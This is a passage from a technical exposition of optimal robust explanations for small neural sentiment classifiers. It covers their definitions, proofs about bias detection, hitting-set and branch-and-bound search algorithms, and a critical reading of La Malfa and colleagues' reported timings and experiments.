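Let $E$ be the set of fixed words. The permitted versions of the whole text are

$$\mathcal{B}_E(t) = \{(x'_1, \dots, x'_l) : x'_i = x_{w_i} \text{ if } w_i \in E,\;\; x'_i \in \mathcal{B}(w_i) \text{ otherwise}\}$$

Each fixed word keeps its own vector, and each freed word takes any vector in its perturbation set. The freed words move independently of one another, so the set includes combinations that would make no sense as a sentence. $E$ is a robust explanation if

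$$\forall x' \in \mathcal{B}_E(t): \; M(x') = M(x)$$

This means the network assigns every permitted version to the same class as the original. The condition sets no minimum margin, so the margin may fall almost to zero.

Now let $F$ be the set of all words in the text and $\mathcal{C}(w)$ the cost of word $w$, which must be positive. An *optimal robust explanation* is any solution of

$$E^* \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{E \subseteq F} \sum_{w \in E} \mathcal{C}(w) \quad \text{subject to } E \text{ being robust}$$

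An optimal robust explanation is a robust set with the lowest total cost. There is always at least one, because fixing the whole text is robust, and there can be several if their costs tie.

If every word in "brilliant moving funny film" has the same cost, the optimal explanation is the one with the fewest words, {brilliant}. If "brilliant" costs 3 and each other word costs 1, {moving, funny} becomes optimal because its total cost is only 2. The two explanations tie when "brilliant" costs 2. A user might raise the cost of "brilliant" to find out whether the rest of the review supports the label without the most obvious word of praise.

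La Malfa and colleagues justify equal costs with two measures from Anchors. *Precision* is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the explanation's words stay in place and the others change at random. A robust explanation has a precision of 1 if the random changes stay within the perturbation sets. *Coverage* is the probability that a randomly changed text still contains all of the explanation's words. Adding a word to an explanation cannot raise its coverage, so La Malfa and colleagues consider it sensible to keep explanations short.

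However, that result only compares a set with larger sets that contain it. The shortest explanation is the easiest to read, but a longer one made of different words can apply to more texts. Suppose the random changes keep "brilliant" 10 per cent of the time, and keep "moving" and "funny" 90 per cent of the time each, independently. Then {brilliant} has a coverage of 10 per cent, and {moving, funny} has a coverage of 81 per cent.

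### The effect of limiting the changes

An abductive explanation $S$ has to satisfy $S \wedge N \models y$, where $N$ describes the network and $y$ is the prediction. Let $B$ be the statement that every word is within its perturbation set. The condition for a robust explanation is then

$$S \wedge B \wedge N \models y$$

The only difference is $B$, which rules out counterexamples that move a word too far.

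When $\varepsilon$ or $k$ increases, the cost of an optimal explanation stays the same or rises. Each perturbation set still contains everything it contained before, so every counterexample remains valid and new ones may appear. A set of fixed words that wasn't robust therefore can't become robust.

The smallest explanation for the "lord of the rings" review is already all ten words when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so it must also be the whole text for every larger $\varepsilon$ and when there is no limit. No set of nine words is robust, so moving any one of the ten words alone, even "of", by at most 0.1 can flip the label. The full text is useless as an explanation, but needing all of it shows that the prediction is very fragile.

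Limits of this kind have since become common. *VeriX* (2022) credits La Malfa and colleagues with introducing bounded changes and calls the resulting explanations "distance-restricted". *FAME* (2026) includes the limits in its basic definition of an abductive explanation.

### Why a cheapest set has no unnecessary words

Let $\varphi$ be the formula $(B \wedge N) \rightarrow y$, which roughly means "if every word is within its limits, the network predicts $y$". La Malfa and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that an optimal robust explanation is both a *minimum satisfying assignment* and a prime implicant of $\varphi$, which are two older ideas in logic.

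A minimum satisfying assignment gives values to some of a formula's variables, at the lowest possible cost, so that the formula is true whatever values the other variables take. In 2012, Dillig, Dillig and colleagues, in *Minimum Satisfying Assignments for SMT*, presented the first algorithm for finding such assignments in formulas that combine logic with theories such as arithmetic. One of their examples is

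$$x + y + w > 0 \;\;\text{ or }\;\; x + y + z + w < 5$$

where each variable costs 1. Setting $z$ to 0 is enough, because $x + y + w$ is always either above 0 or below 5. Setting $x$, $y$ and $w$ to −1 and $z$ to 5 also works, and freeing any one of the four could make the formula false. That assignment is irreducible, but it costs four times as much as the cheapest one. Dillig and colleagues point out that the gap between an irreducible assignment and a minimum one can be arbitrarily large.

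Explanations are more restricted because they can only use values that the input has. For an input where $x$, $y$ and $w$ are −1 and $z$ is 5, the only explanation is all four values. The single-variable assignment $z = 0$ can't be used because $z$ is 5.

The proposition depends on this restriction. Without it, giving a single word a vector outside its perturbation set would satisfy $\varphi$, because the "if" part would be false and the whole formula would be true regardless of what the network predicts. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that, for this reason, their explanations are a special case of minimum satisfying assignments.

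The claim about prime implicants follows from the positive costs. Suppose a cheapest robust set $E^*$ contained unnecessary words. Removing them would leave a cheaper robust set, which is a contradiction. So a cheapest set is always irreducible. If "film" cost nothing, this argument would fail, because {brilliant, film} would cost the same as {brilliant}.

An irreducible set doesn't always have the lowest cost, as {moving, funny} shows when costs are equal. Some later work still calls irreducible explanations "optimal". *VeriX* calls the smallest explanation "globally optimal" and leaves finding it as an interesting problem. De Palma and colleagues use "optimal" for the result of a single pass through the features with a complete verifier, so {moving, funny} would be optimal by their standard even at equal costs.

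### Requiring certain words

Users can also restrict which explanations the program considers. An *include constraint* requires the explanation $E$ to contain a given set of words $F'$ ($F' \subseteq E$). This can repair an explanation from LIME or Anchors that isn't robust. The program keeps the original words and finds the lowest-cost additions that make the set robust. A solution always exists, because adding $F'$ to any robust explanation gives another robust explanation.

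Suppose a heuristic method highlights only "moving". The other three words can together lower the margin by 5.2, more than the available 4.5. Adding "film" reduces the possible drop only to 5, but adding "funny" reduces it to 3.2 and adding "brilliant" to 2.2. If all words have equal cost, {moving, funny} and {brilliant, moving} are therefore both optimal repairs.

If the method had highlighted "film" instead, the best repair would be {brilliant, film}, the smallest robust set that contains "film", even though "film" contributes nothing to the guarantee. A repair adds as few words as possible but never removes a badly chosen one, so the result may not be irreducible. La Malfa and colleagues argue that a minimal extension largely preserves what made the original explanation useful. That is reasonable if the original words were well chosen and the repair adds only a few.

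### Excluding protected words

An *exclude constraint* requires the explanation $F'$ to avoid a set of words $E$, so that $F' \cap E = \emptyset$. There may be no robust explanation that satisfies it. La Malfa and colleagues test for this by giving each excluded word a higher cost than all the allowed words combined. Any set that avoids the excluded words then has a lower total cost than any set that contains one, so if the lowest-cost robust set contains an excluded word, every robust explanation contains at least one.

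Suppose a user excludes "brilliant" and "moving". "Funny" and "film" cost 1 each, so each excluded word can be given a cost of 3, which is more than those two combined. The lowest-cost robust set is {brilliant}, at 3. {funny, film} costs only 2, so neither it nor any of its subsets can be robust.

La Malfa and colleagues use exclude constraints to detect bias, following Darwiche and Hirth. The user lists protected words that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the name of a film's director. A decision is *biased* if some permitted change to the protected words alone alters it:

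$$\exists x' \in \mathcal{B}_{F \setminus F'}(t): \; M(x') \ne M(x)$$

The set $F \setminus F'$ contains all the unprotected words, which stay fixed. By Proposition 2, a decision is biased exactly when every robust explanation contains a protected word.

For the first direction of the proof, suppose that every robust explanation contains a protected word. The set of all unprotected words contains none, so it can't be robust. Some permitted change to the protected words alone therefore alters the prediction, so the decision is biased.

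Now suppose that a robust explanation $E$ contains no protected words. Any change that leaves all the unprotected words in place also leaves $E$ in place, so $\mathcal{B}_{F \setminus F'}(t) \subseteq \mathcal{B}_E(t)$. Because $E$ is robust, the prediction is the same throughout $\mathcal{B}_E(t)$, and hence throughout $\mathcal{B}_{F \setminus F'}(t)$. Changing only the protected words therefore cannot alter the prediction, and the decision is unbiased.

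This second direction is one of the places where a freed word must be able to keep its own vector. Unprotected words outside $E$ are fixed in the smaller set but freed in the larger one, so the larger set contains the smaller one only if these words' own vectors are permitted.

The table applies the proposition to the four-word review, where a drop of more than 4.5 flips the label.

| Protected words | Largest drop from changing them | Biased? | Smallest robust explanation without them |
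|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 3 | no | {moving, funny} |
| moving, funny | 4 | no | {brilliant} |
| brilliant, film | 3.2 | no | {moving, funny} |
| brilliant, moving | 5 | yes | none |

Protecting "brilliant" and "moving" together gives a biased decision because 5 exceeds 4.5, although protecting either word alone does not. Testing protected words one at a time would therefore miss this bias.

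The proof also shows that a single robustness query can detect bias, without a search for an optimal explanation. The query fixes every unprotected word and frees every protected word. If the decision is biased, a complete verifier returns a counterexample that demonstrates it. The search is still useful when the decision is unbiased, because it can find a short explanation that supports the prediction without any protected words.

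### What this definition of bias leaves out

The result depends heavily on which replacements are permitted. Suppose a classifier learned to favour films by certain directors. Because training tends to group words that affect the task in the same way, it might place the favoured names close together and far from the others. The box around one favoured name could then contain only other favoured names, and the test would miss the bias. A larger $k$ might include other names, but it would also permit replacements unrelated to directors. It would be more sensible to list the relevant names and draw the box around those, which the definition allows because one can compute a box around any set of embedded words.

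The definition also covers only one decision at a time. As Lisa's admission showed, an unbiased decision can still show that the classifier is biased if one of the decision's irreducible explanations contains a protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth proved this for yes-or-no features, but similar reasoning works for bounded changes to words.

Suppose that only "brilliant" is protected. The decision about the review is unbiased, since changing that word can lower the margin by at most 3. But if a change to "moving" first lowers the margin by 2, only 2.5 remains, and changing "brilliant" can then flip the label. The classifier would make a biased decision about that altered review. This follows from {brilliant} being an irreducible explanation, because some combination of changes must then flip the label, and restoring "brilliant" must always restore it. The altered review may be a sequence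 of vectors that matches no real text, so this is weaker evidence of bias than two actual reviews that the classifier treats differently.

The test also considers only the words the user lists, in the positions where they occur. If the user lists only a director's name, the test can miss a classifier that ignores the name but reacts to the title of her previous film, or to the word "her". If a review doesn't name the director, there is nothing to change, so the definition counts the decision as unbiased even if adding the name would flip it.

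Finally, the definition of bias is binary. A decision counts as biased whether one extreme vector flips the label or almost every replacement does. The definition also doesn't consider whether the dependence is unfair. The decision that depends on "brilliant" and "moving" is formally biased, although these words are good reasons to classify a film review as positive.

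## 2021: two algorithms for finding the cheapest explanation

A text of 25 words has 33,554,432 subsets, and checking them all at one second per robustness query would take more than a year. La Malfa and colleagues presented two algorithms that can find a cheapest robust explanation without checking most of the subsets. The first starts with no words fixed and uses counterexamples to work out which words it has to fix. The second starts with every word fixed and searches for the set of words with the highest total cost that it can free together. Both can take exponential time in the worst case, but each is fast on some texts where the other is slow.

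### Hitting the counterexamples

The first algorithm records the set of words that each counterexample changes. A robust explanation must hold at least one of those words fixed to rule out that counterexample, so every robust explanation is a hitting set of the recorded sets. The algorithm finds the cheapest hitting set, checks it with the verifier, and records another set if the check fails.

```
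Γ ← empty collection
repeat:
    E ← cheapest set of words that hits every set in Γ
    query the verifier with E fixed and all other words freed
    if the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change:
        return E
    x' ← a counterexample
    I  ← the words that x' moves
    add I to Γ
```

This table shows a run on "brilliant moving funny film", where each word has a cost of 1 and the label flips if the total drop exceeds 4.5.

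| Query | Recorded sets | Proposal | Largest drop | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | fix nothing | 7.2 | counterexample moves "brilliant" and "moving" |
| 2 | {brilliant, moving} | {moving} | 5.2 | counterexample moves "brilliant" and "funny" |
| 3 | {brilliant, moving}, {brilliant, funny} | {brilliant} | 4.2 | proved |

Before the second query, {brilliant} and {moving} both hit the only recorded set at the same cost, and the algorithm happened to propose {moving}. If it had proposed {brilliant}, it would have finished one query earlier. After the second counterexample, "brilliant" is the only single word that hits both sets.

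The first proposal that the verifier proves robust is always optimal. Any robust explanation $R$ hits every set in $\Gamma$. The proposal $E$ is the cheapest set that does, so it costs no more than $R$. If $E$ is also robust, no robust explanation is cheaper. This argument doesn't require a complete list of counterexamples. The review has infinitely many, but two recorded sets were enough.

The same argument works when costs differ. If "brilliant" costs 3 and the other words cost 1 each, the first two queries can go as before. The third proposal is then {moving, funny}, which hits both recorded sets for a cost of 2. The verifier proves that this set is an explanation, since the other two words can lower the margin by at most 3.2.

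The loop always terminates. A counterexample can only move freed words, so the set it adds to $\Gamma$ shares no word with the failed proposal. The proposal hits every earlier set, so the new set differs from all of them, and a text has only finitely many sets of words. The cost of the proposals never falls, so a user who stops the program early has a lower bound on the cost of any robust explanation, but no explanation shorter than the full text.

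Chandrasekaran, Karp and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems*, studied this kind of procedure in general. They call a hitting-set problem *implicit* if there are too many sets to list, but a program can check any proposed solution and return a set that the proposal misses. One of their examples is choosing the fewest points that touch every closed loop in a graph, a collection of points joined by lines. There may be exponentially many loops, but a program can check a proposal by deleting the chosen points and looking for a loop among the rest. Ignatiev and colleagues used the method in 2018 to find the smallest explanations for their tabular networks, and La Malfa and colleagues later adapted it to words with perturbation sets.

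Finding the cheapest hitting set is a hard problem in itself, but it doesn't involve the neural network. Let $z_w$ be 1 if the algorithm fixes word $w$ and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then

$$\min \sum_w \mathcal{C}(w)\,z_w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{w \in I} z_w \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } I \in \Gamma, \qquad z_w \in \{0,1\}$$

Each recorded set adds one constraint. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2023) uses a similar loop to explain constraint problems. It gives such programs to an integer-programming solver and lets the user add further conditions. If no hitting set meets these conditions, no solution to the original problem meets them either.

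Extra conditions of this kind can handle protected words. Suppose "brilliant" and "moving" are protected, so the hitting set may contain neither. The first counterexample in the table moves exactly those two words, so no permitted set can hit it, and the program can stop after a single query and report that the decision is biased. For an include constraint, the solver only has to set $z_w$ to 1 for each required word.

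### Why small counterexamples help

Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the speed of their method depends on which missed set the check returns. For explanations, the most useful counterexamples move very few words. A counterexample that moves all 25 words of a text rules out only the empty set, while one that moves a single word rules out every explanation that leaves that word free, which is half of the 33,554,432 subsets.

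An ordinary robustness query doesn't require a counterexample that moves few words. The verifier may return any point in the region where the prediction changes, including one that moves every freed word a little. If every counterexample for the four-word review did this, the first recorded set would be the entire review. The algorithm could then propose {film}, {funny} and {moving} before reaching {brilliant} at the fifth query.

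The difference grows quickly with the length of the text. In the "lord of the rings" review, any one of the ten words can flip the label at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The algorithm would record ten sets and finish with its eleventh proposal if each counterexample moved one word, but it would have to propose all 1,024 subsets in order of size if each counterexample moved every freed word.

La Malfa and colleagues found that the basic algorithm often failed to finish in a reasonable time when the perturbation sets were large. They therefore added a routine that searches for *sparse adversarial attacks*, which are counterexamples that move only a few words. The routine starts with some number of words $k$ and keeps lowering it:

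```
while k > 0 and the budget is not used up:
    P ← random attacks that move k freed words and flip the label
    if P is empty:
        lower the budget by 1 and try again
    otherwise:
        a ← the most effective attack in P
        lower k and the budget by 1
return a
```

To build each attack, the routine picks $k$ words at random and applies the *fast gradient sign method*. The gradient gives the direction in which moving each coordinate would harm the prediction, at least for very small moves. The method moves every coordinate of the chosen words by a fixed step in its harmful direction and keeps the result inside the perturbation set. The routine then runs the network to see whether the label has flipped. This takes far less time than a proof because it evaluates the network at a single point.

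La Malfa and colleagues took the idea of random search from work on images and malware, including *Sparse-RS* (2020). That method makes a random change to its current attack, keeps the change if it improves the attack, and otherwise tries again. It doesn't use gradients, so it also works on a network whose internals are hidden. An explainer has access to the whole network, so it can use gradients.

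In the four-word review, only two of the six word pairs can flip the label. A random search may miss both and return a set of three words instead. This can slow the algorithm down but can't make its answer wrong, because every set the routine records comes from a real counterexample, and every robust explanation has to hit it. La Malfa and colleagues add these sets in batches, so one failed query can supply many constraints for the next proposal.

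The attack can also fail completely, because the gradient describes the network near the original text and the harmful direction may be different farther away. This failure does not prove robustness. If the verifier has established that the prediction can change but the attack finds nothing, $\Gamma$ stays the same and the algorithm proposes the same explanation forever. Using the verifier's own counterexample breaks this loop, even if it moves more words than one would like. The 2021 pseudocode for the algorithm with attacks omits this fallback, but it is easy to add because Marabou and Neurify both supply the counterexample.

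If the verifier runs out of time, a program could record all the freed words as a set to hit, which forces the next proposal to fix at least one of them. The explanation it eventually returns would still be robust, but it might not be the cheapest, because the unproved proposal might also have been robust.

### Freeing as much as possible

The second algorithm searches for the words that can be freed. The total cost of the words in a text is constant, so minimising the cost of the fixed words is the same as maximising the cost of the freed ones. Dillig and colleagues call a set of variables *universal* if the other variables can be given values that keep the formula true for all values of the set. A costliest such set is a *maximum universal subset*, and the other variables, with those values, form a minimum satisfying assignment. For a text, the maximum universal subset is the costliest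 set of words that can all be free without changing the prediction, and the remaining words are the optimal robust explanation.

If a set of words can't be free together, adding more words to it won't help, so the algorithm can build up a set one word at a time and abandon it as soon as a query fails.

```
SEARCH(freed, candidates, L):
    if there are no candidates or their total cost ≤ L:
        return the empty set
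    best ← empty set
    choose a word w from candidates
    rest ← candidates without w

    if the prediction holds with freed and w all free:
        rest' ← SHRINK(freed and w, rest)
        Y ← SEARCH(freed and w, rest', L − cost(w))
        if cost(Y) + cost(w) > L:
            best ← Y and w
            L ← cost(Y) + cost(w)

    Y ← SEARCH(freed, rest, L)
    if cost(Y) > L:
        best ← Y
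    return best

explanation ← all words except SEARCH(no words, all words, 0)
```

The algorithm uses a *branch-and-bound* search. For each word, it considers one branch in which the word is free and one in which it stays fixed. The bound $L$ is the cost that a new set of free words has to exceed. If freeing all the remaining candidates would not exceed $L$, the algorithm skips the branch without calling the verifier. When it frees a word, it subtracts that word's cost from $L$ to get the bound for the remaining words.

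The *shrink* step checks each remaining candidate separately. If adding a candidate to the words that are already free could flip the label, the algorithm removes that candidate from the whole branch, because no larger set in the branch could include it.

On the four-word review, the algorithm works from left to right and first frees "brilliant", for a possible drop of 3. Adding "moving" or "funny" would raise the drop to 5, so the shrink step removes both and leaves "film". The best set that includes "brilliant" is {brilliant, film}, at a cost of 2.

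The algorithm then tries keeping "brilliant" fixed. The other three words cost 3 in total, which is more than the current bound of 2, so it searches this branch. It frees "moving", "funny" and "film" in turn, for a possible drop of 4.2, and the bound rises to 3. It then goes back to consider fixing "moving" as well, but that leaves only "funny" and "film", which cost 2 in total, so it skips that branch. The maximum universal subset is {moving, funny, film}, and the explanation is {brilliant}.

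A search that only frees words in sequence would have stopped at {brilliant, film} and returned the longer explanation {moving, funny}. Branch and bound avoids this by undoing its first decision, but it makes more queries. The run above queries the verifier on eight different sets of freed words, compared with three for the hitting-set run.

The order in which the algorithm considers the words affects how many queries it needs. If it works from right to left, it finds {film, funny, moving} almost immediately, and the bound then eliminates every other branch, so the run takes only six different queries.

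Dillig and colleagues recommend starting with the variables that are most likely to stay fixed. If freeing a variable immediately makes the formula fail, the search can skip one of that variable's two branches. But starting with "brilliant" is slower for the review because no single word can flip the label, so the first query eliminates neither branch. La Malfa and colleagues start with the words that have the highest cost, which makes no difference when all the costs are equal.

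Dillig and colleagues also compute a rough solution beforehand and use its cost to set the initial bound, whereas the 2021 version starts with a bound of zero. An irreducible explanation could provide a higher starting bound. For the review, {moving, funny} leaves two words free, so the search could begin with a bound of 2. However, Dillig and colleagues found that irreducible assignments gave poor cost estimates and poor variable orders in practice, and they used the logical structure of their formulas to find better ones.

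La Malfa and colleagues credit the shrink step with reducing verifier calls. That makes sense in a large search, where the algorithm might otherwise test the same hopeless word in many branches. But the step doesn't save calls on every text. Without it, the two runs on the review would take seven and four calls instead of eight and six.

This search can also handle protected words easily by starting with them already free, so they can't end up in the explanation. If "brilliant" is protected, the algorithm can add only "film" to the freed words, which leaves {moving, funny}. As before, the program should first check that the protected words can be free together, since otherwise no explanation can exclude them all.

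Both algorithms return one optimal explanation, even if several have the same cost. La Malfa and colleagues point out that once the lowest cost is known, a program can list every combination of words with that cost and ask the verifier about each. If every word has the same cost, this means checking 120 sets for a three-word explanation of a ten-word text, and 53,130 for a five-word explanation of a 25-word text. Listing them all is therefore practical only for short texts or very short explanations.

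### Where the time goes

The hitting-set algorithm makes a few difficult queries to the verifier. The first frees the entire text, and later ones still leave most of the words free if the proposals are short. These are the largest regions a verifier could be given. But every query except the last only needs a counterexample, which is often much easier to find than a proof over such a region.

Branch and bound starts with one free word and gradually enlarges the region. Its early queries should be easier, because interval bounds and linear relaxations are tighter over small regions. But it can make many more of them, and each one that succeeds requires a proof. If the optimal explanation is shorter than the whole text, both algorithms must eventually prove that the prediction holds when every word outside that explanation is free.

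As a result, the hitting-set algorithm tends to do better when explanations are short. For example, suppose a text has 25 words of equal cost, one word can flip the label by itself, and fixing that word is enough to guarantee the prediction. If its counterexample changes only that word, the hitting-set algorithm finishes in two queries. Branch and bound has to free the other 24 words one by one, which takes 25 queries, or 278 distinct queries if it runs the shrink step after each freed word.

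Branch and bound has the advantage over the hitting-set algorithm when explanations are long. For the "lord of the rings" review, it makes ten queries, each freeing a different single word, and returns the whole text when all ten fail. The hitting-set algorithm needs about as many queries even if every counterexample changes only one word, and its early queries free nearly the whole review.

Ignatiev, Previti and Marques-Silva (2016) had already compared the two approaches on logical formulas in *On Finding Minimum Satisfying Assignments*, testing their hitting-set solver against MISTRAL, the leading branch-and-bound solver. The original test formulas were too easy, so they joined each one with "or" to a difficult puzzle. One puzzle was whether pigeons can each have a hole to themselves when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. The answer is always no, so adding the puzzle doesn't change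 the solution, but it makes the formula harder to check.

At the easiest pigeon setting, both solvers solved all 373 formulas, in an average of 4.7 seconds for the hitting-set solver and 149.4 seconds for MISTRAL, which uses branch and bound. At the hardest, with a limit of one hour per formula, the hitting-set solver solved 371 and MISTRAL solved nine. The hitting-set solver started with some single-variable sets already recorded, and after each failed check it added the full set of free variables without reducing it. A program therefore doesn't always have to reduce the counterexamples it finds, though these results don't show whether it could work without any small sets.

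### The reported times

La Malfa and colleagues compared three versions on five texts, with a two-hour limit per run. The words could move within $\varepsilon$-balls. All times are in seconds.

| Text | ε | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 87.66 | 8.67 | 47.56 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 114.99 | 10.49 | 0.44 |
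| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | over two hours | 79.2 | 0.79 |
| "so your entire day…" | 0.1 | over two hours | 1,520.80 | 0.44 |
| "I just seen ur tweetz…" | 0.05 | over two hours | 159.11 | 930.83 |

The attacks made the hitting-set algorithm about ten times faster on the first two texts and let it finish the other three. La Malfa and colleagues presented these texts as examples of what the attacks made possible, so the improvement on a typical text may be smaller.

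Of the two better versions, hitting sets with attacks was five to six times faster on the first and last texts, and branch and bound was faster on the other three. On the fourth, branch and bound took less than half a second, while the hitting-set algorithm took 25 minutes. The length of a text is a poor guide to its difficulty, since "insanely hilarious!" took branch and bound about 100 times as long as the sentence about the dreadful film.

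Given such differences, it would make sense to run both algorithms at the same time and stop when either finishes. Both guarantee an explanation with the lowest cost, so it doesn't matter which finishes first. On these five texts, this would have taken at most 159 seconds per text.

A second comparison covers three sizes of $\varepsilon$-ball. La Malfa and colleagues don't state whether the hitting-set times include the attacks.

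| ε | Words in explanation | Branch and bound, seconds | Hitting sets, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8.08 ± 7.9 | 63.70 ± 63.69 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176.22 ± 175.92 | 339.96 ± 334.66 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,539.75 ± 2,539.14 | 3,563.4 ± 3,535.84 |

If the first number in each cell is a mean, branch and bound was faster on average at every $\varepsilon$. It was nearly 8 times faster at the smallest $\varepsilon$ but only 1.4 times faster at the largest. A tenfold increase in $\varepsilon$ made branch and bound about 300 times slower and hitting sets about 56 times slower.

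However, the spreads for the times are suspiciously large, nearly equal to the means. La Malfa and colleagues don't define the "±" sign. If it indicates a standard deviation, the times varied so much that the means are poor estimates of how long a typical text takes.

More likely, each cell gives the midpoint between the smallest and largest values, plus or minus half their difference. The explanation lengths would then range from 0 to 10 words, from 1 to 10 and from 5 to 10. These are all whole numbers, and they fit the networks with ten input words that La Malfa and colleagues used for their other $\varepsilon$-ball examples. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, branch and bound would take from 0.6 to 5,079 seconds, and hitting sets from 28 to 7,099 seconds. The last figure is just under the two-hour limit in the other comparison.

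If that reading is correct, the table contains no averages. Each pair of numbers depends only on the fastest and slowest runs, so a single difficult text could account for the entire difference between the algorithms. Branch and bound would still have the shorter worst case at all three sizes, but readers couldn't tell from the figures which algorithm is faster on most texts.

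## 2021: what the experiments found

The timings show only that the algorithms can finish. To test whether the results were useful, La Malfa and colleagues explained the decisions of classifiers that label short texts positive or negative, looked for faults in those classifiers, and checked how many Anchors explanations had a valid guarantee.

### Small networks and hand-picked texts

La Malfa and colleagues took texts from three standard collections: film reviews from SST and IMDB, and posts from Twitter. They chose 40 from each, half positive and half negative.

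| | SST | Twitter | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 117,220 | 1.55 million | 25,000 |
| Longest input used, in words | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Parameters per network | 1,300–10,000 | 3,000–18,000 | 5,000–17,000 |
| Test accuracy | 0.82–0.89 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.69–0.81 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Some of the accuracies quoted for individual networks fall outside these ranges, and one Twitter network had an accuracy of only 0.74.

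The networks had three to six layers and were either *fully connected* or *convolutional*. In a fully connected network, every neuron takes in the whole output of the previous layer. A convolutional network also has layers that apply the same few weights to each run of neighbouring words. Each word was represented by only five numbers, in an embedding trained on sentiment data, because larger embeddings made the guarantees harder to prove. Even so, a text of 100 words was a point with 500 coordinates. The largest network that La Malfa and colleagues could handle was a fully connected one with 100 input words.

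These networks were tiny even for 2021. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) describes the leading language models of the time as having hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as the largest network in the table.

The 40 texts per collection weren't a random sample either. La Malfa and colleagues deliberately included some with extreme opinions and some that classifiers often get wrong, such as those with double negatives. This helps find interesting cases, but the percentages below describe only these texts, not reviews or tweets in general.

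### A misread double negative

A fully connected network labelled a mildly positive SST review, "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", as negative. From the explanation, La Malfa and colleagues concluded that the network can't recognise "not" and "dreadful" as a double negative and instead treats "not" as a sign of a bad review. They blamed a similar oversensitivity to strong words for an error on a cheerful tweet, "Morning!! Beautiful isn't it! What you got planned for today?"

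This diagnosis is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. If "not" is in an optimal robust explanation, the label depends on it in some way, because freeing it along with the words already free would allow the label to change. A network that combined "not" and "dreadful" but wrongly scored the pair as negative could have the same explanation. Deleting "not" and running the classifier again would easily distinguish the two cases. If the network treats "not" as negative in itself, the score should become more positive, even though the review's meaning becomes more negative.

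The same sentence appears among La Malfa and colleagues' examples for a convolutional network, which classified it correctly, so the error isn't one that every network of this size makes. Combining neighbouring words may have helped the convolutional network, though one example isn't enough to establish that.

### Names that no explanation can leave out

La Malfa and colleagues also used exclude constraints to look for decisions that depend on proper names. They printed two SST examples in which every robust explanation contains a name. Both came from a network that takes ten words as input, so the reviews break off early:

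- "Austin Powers in Goldmember has the right stuff for silly"
- "Star/producer Salma Hayek and director Julie Taymor have infused Frida"

Half the words in the second fragment are names. The full review later calls the film "a masterful work of art", but the network's input doesn't include that part. It is unsurprising that the label depends on the names, since the input contains little other useful information.

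The size of the perturbation sets also matters. For most of their printed examples, La Malfa and colleagues drew each box to enclose at most 25 neighbours. They used 27 for the Austin Powers review but 375 for the one about *Frida*. In a space with only five dimensions, a box enclosing 375 words could easily include words of strong praise or blame, which a classifier should respond to. The Austin Powers review is therefore better evidence of a fault than the *Frida* review.

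A third example used the input "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida". The protected word was "Derrida", and each freed word could move by at most 0.05. The explanation fixed seven of the ten words: "Whether", "or", "are", "enlightened", "by", "any" and "Derrida". Every robust explanation must include "Derrida", so moving that word alone by up to 0.05 can flip the label.

The fragment expresses almost no opinion, but the network still has to choose between positive and negative, so the margin may have been close to zero. With a small enough margin, almost any word can flip the label, including a philosopher's name. In the "lord of the rings" review, moving "of" alone was enough to flip it, so by the formal definition that decision is biased with respect to "of".

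La Malfa and colleagues' examples prove that changing a name can change the label, but not that the classifier is more sensitive to names than to other words. Testing the second claim would require protecting ordinary words in the same texts and checking whether the test fails less often than it does for names. They don't report that comparison.

Ribeiro and colleagues had seen the same effect of a small margin in Anchors. Their classifier gave one person a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of the person's 12 features. They noted that such an explanation reveals little except that the decision was close, and thought LIME might be more informative in such cases.

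### Whose fault is "film"?

Some explanations included words that seem irrelevant to sentiment, such as "film" and "and". La Malfa and colleagues saw this more often in their weaker networks and attributed it to shortcomings of the classifier, though the explanation method might be at fault instead.

An optimal explanation has no unnecessary words, so if it contains "film", the network's prediction must depend on that word somewhere in the permitted region. Lopardo and colleagues proved a similar result for an idealised version of Anchors that tries every set of words.

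The response may be very weak, though. Take "brilliant moving funny film" again, where the largest possible drops are 3, 2, 2 and 0.2, but suppose the margin is 4.1 instead of 4.5. Fixing only "brilliant" now leaves a possible drop of 4.2, which is just too much. The smallest robust explanations have two words, and there are four of them:

| Fixed words | Largest drop from the freed words |
|---|---|
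| brilliant, film | 4.0 |
| brilliant, moving | 2.2 |
| brilliant, funny | 2.2 |
| moving, funny | 3.2 |

When the words have equal costs, the program may return any of these. If it returns {brilliant, film}, a reader could think the classifier gives "film" strangely high importance, although the word only closes a gap of 0.1. Raising the cost of "film" to 1.1 would rule out that answer and leave the other three tied. Listing all the optimal explanations would also show that "film" is replaceable.

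The perturbation set is another possible cause. Training on sentiment does little to place "film" near words with related meanings, so the neighbours that define its box may have nothing to do with films. If they are also far away, the box will be large, and freeing "film" will make the label easier to flip. One way to check is to replace the freed words with their actual neighbours. If some combination of real words flips the label, the problem is probably in the classifier, but if only vectors between the words flip it, the odd result may come from the box.

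The evidence that better classifiers give more sensible explanations consists of a few printed examples, which La Malfa and colleagues judged by eye. For IMDB, they compared fully connected networks that took 25, 50 and 100 input words and had accuracies of 0.70, 0.77 and 0.81, respectively. The more accurate networks also took longer texts, which could have accounted for any improvement in the explanations.

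Judging an explanation by eye also requires knowing what a sensible one would look like. Chen (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argues that explanations can teach people where a model separates its classes, but can't help them recognise its errors unless they bring their own intuitions. An English speaker knows that "and" shouldn't make a review positive. The same explanation would be much less help in finding faults to a reader who didn't know this.

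### How Anchors chooses its words

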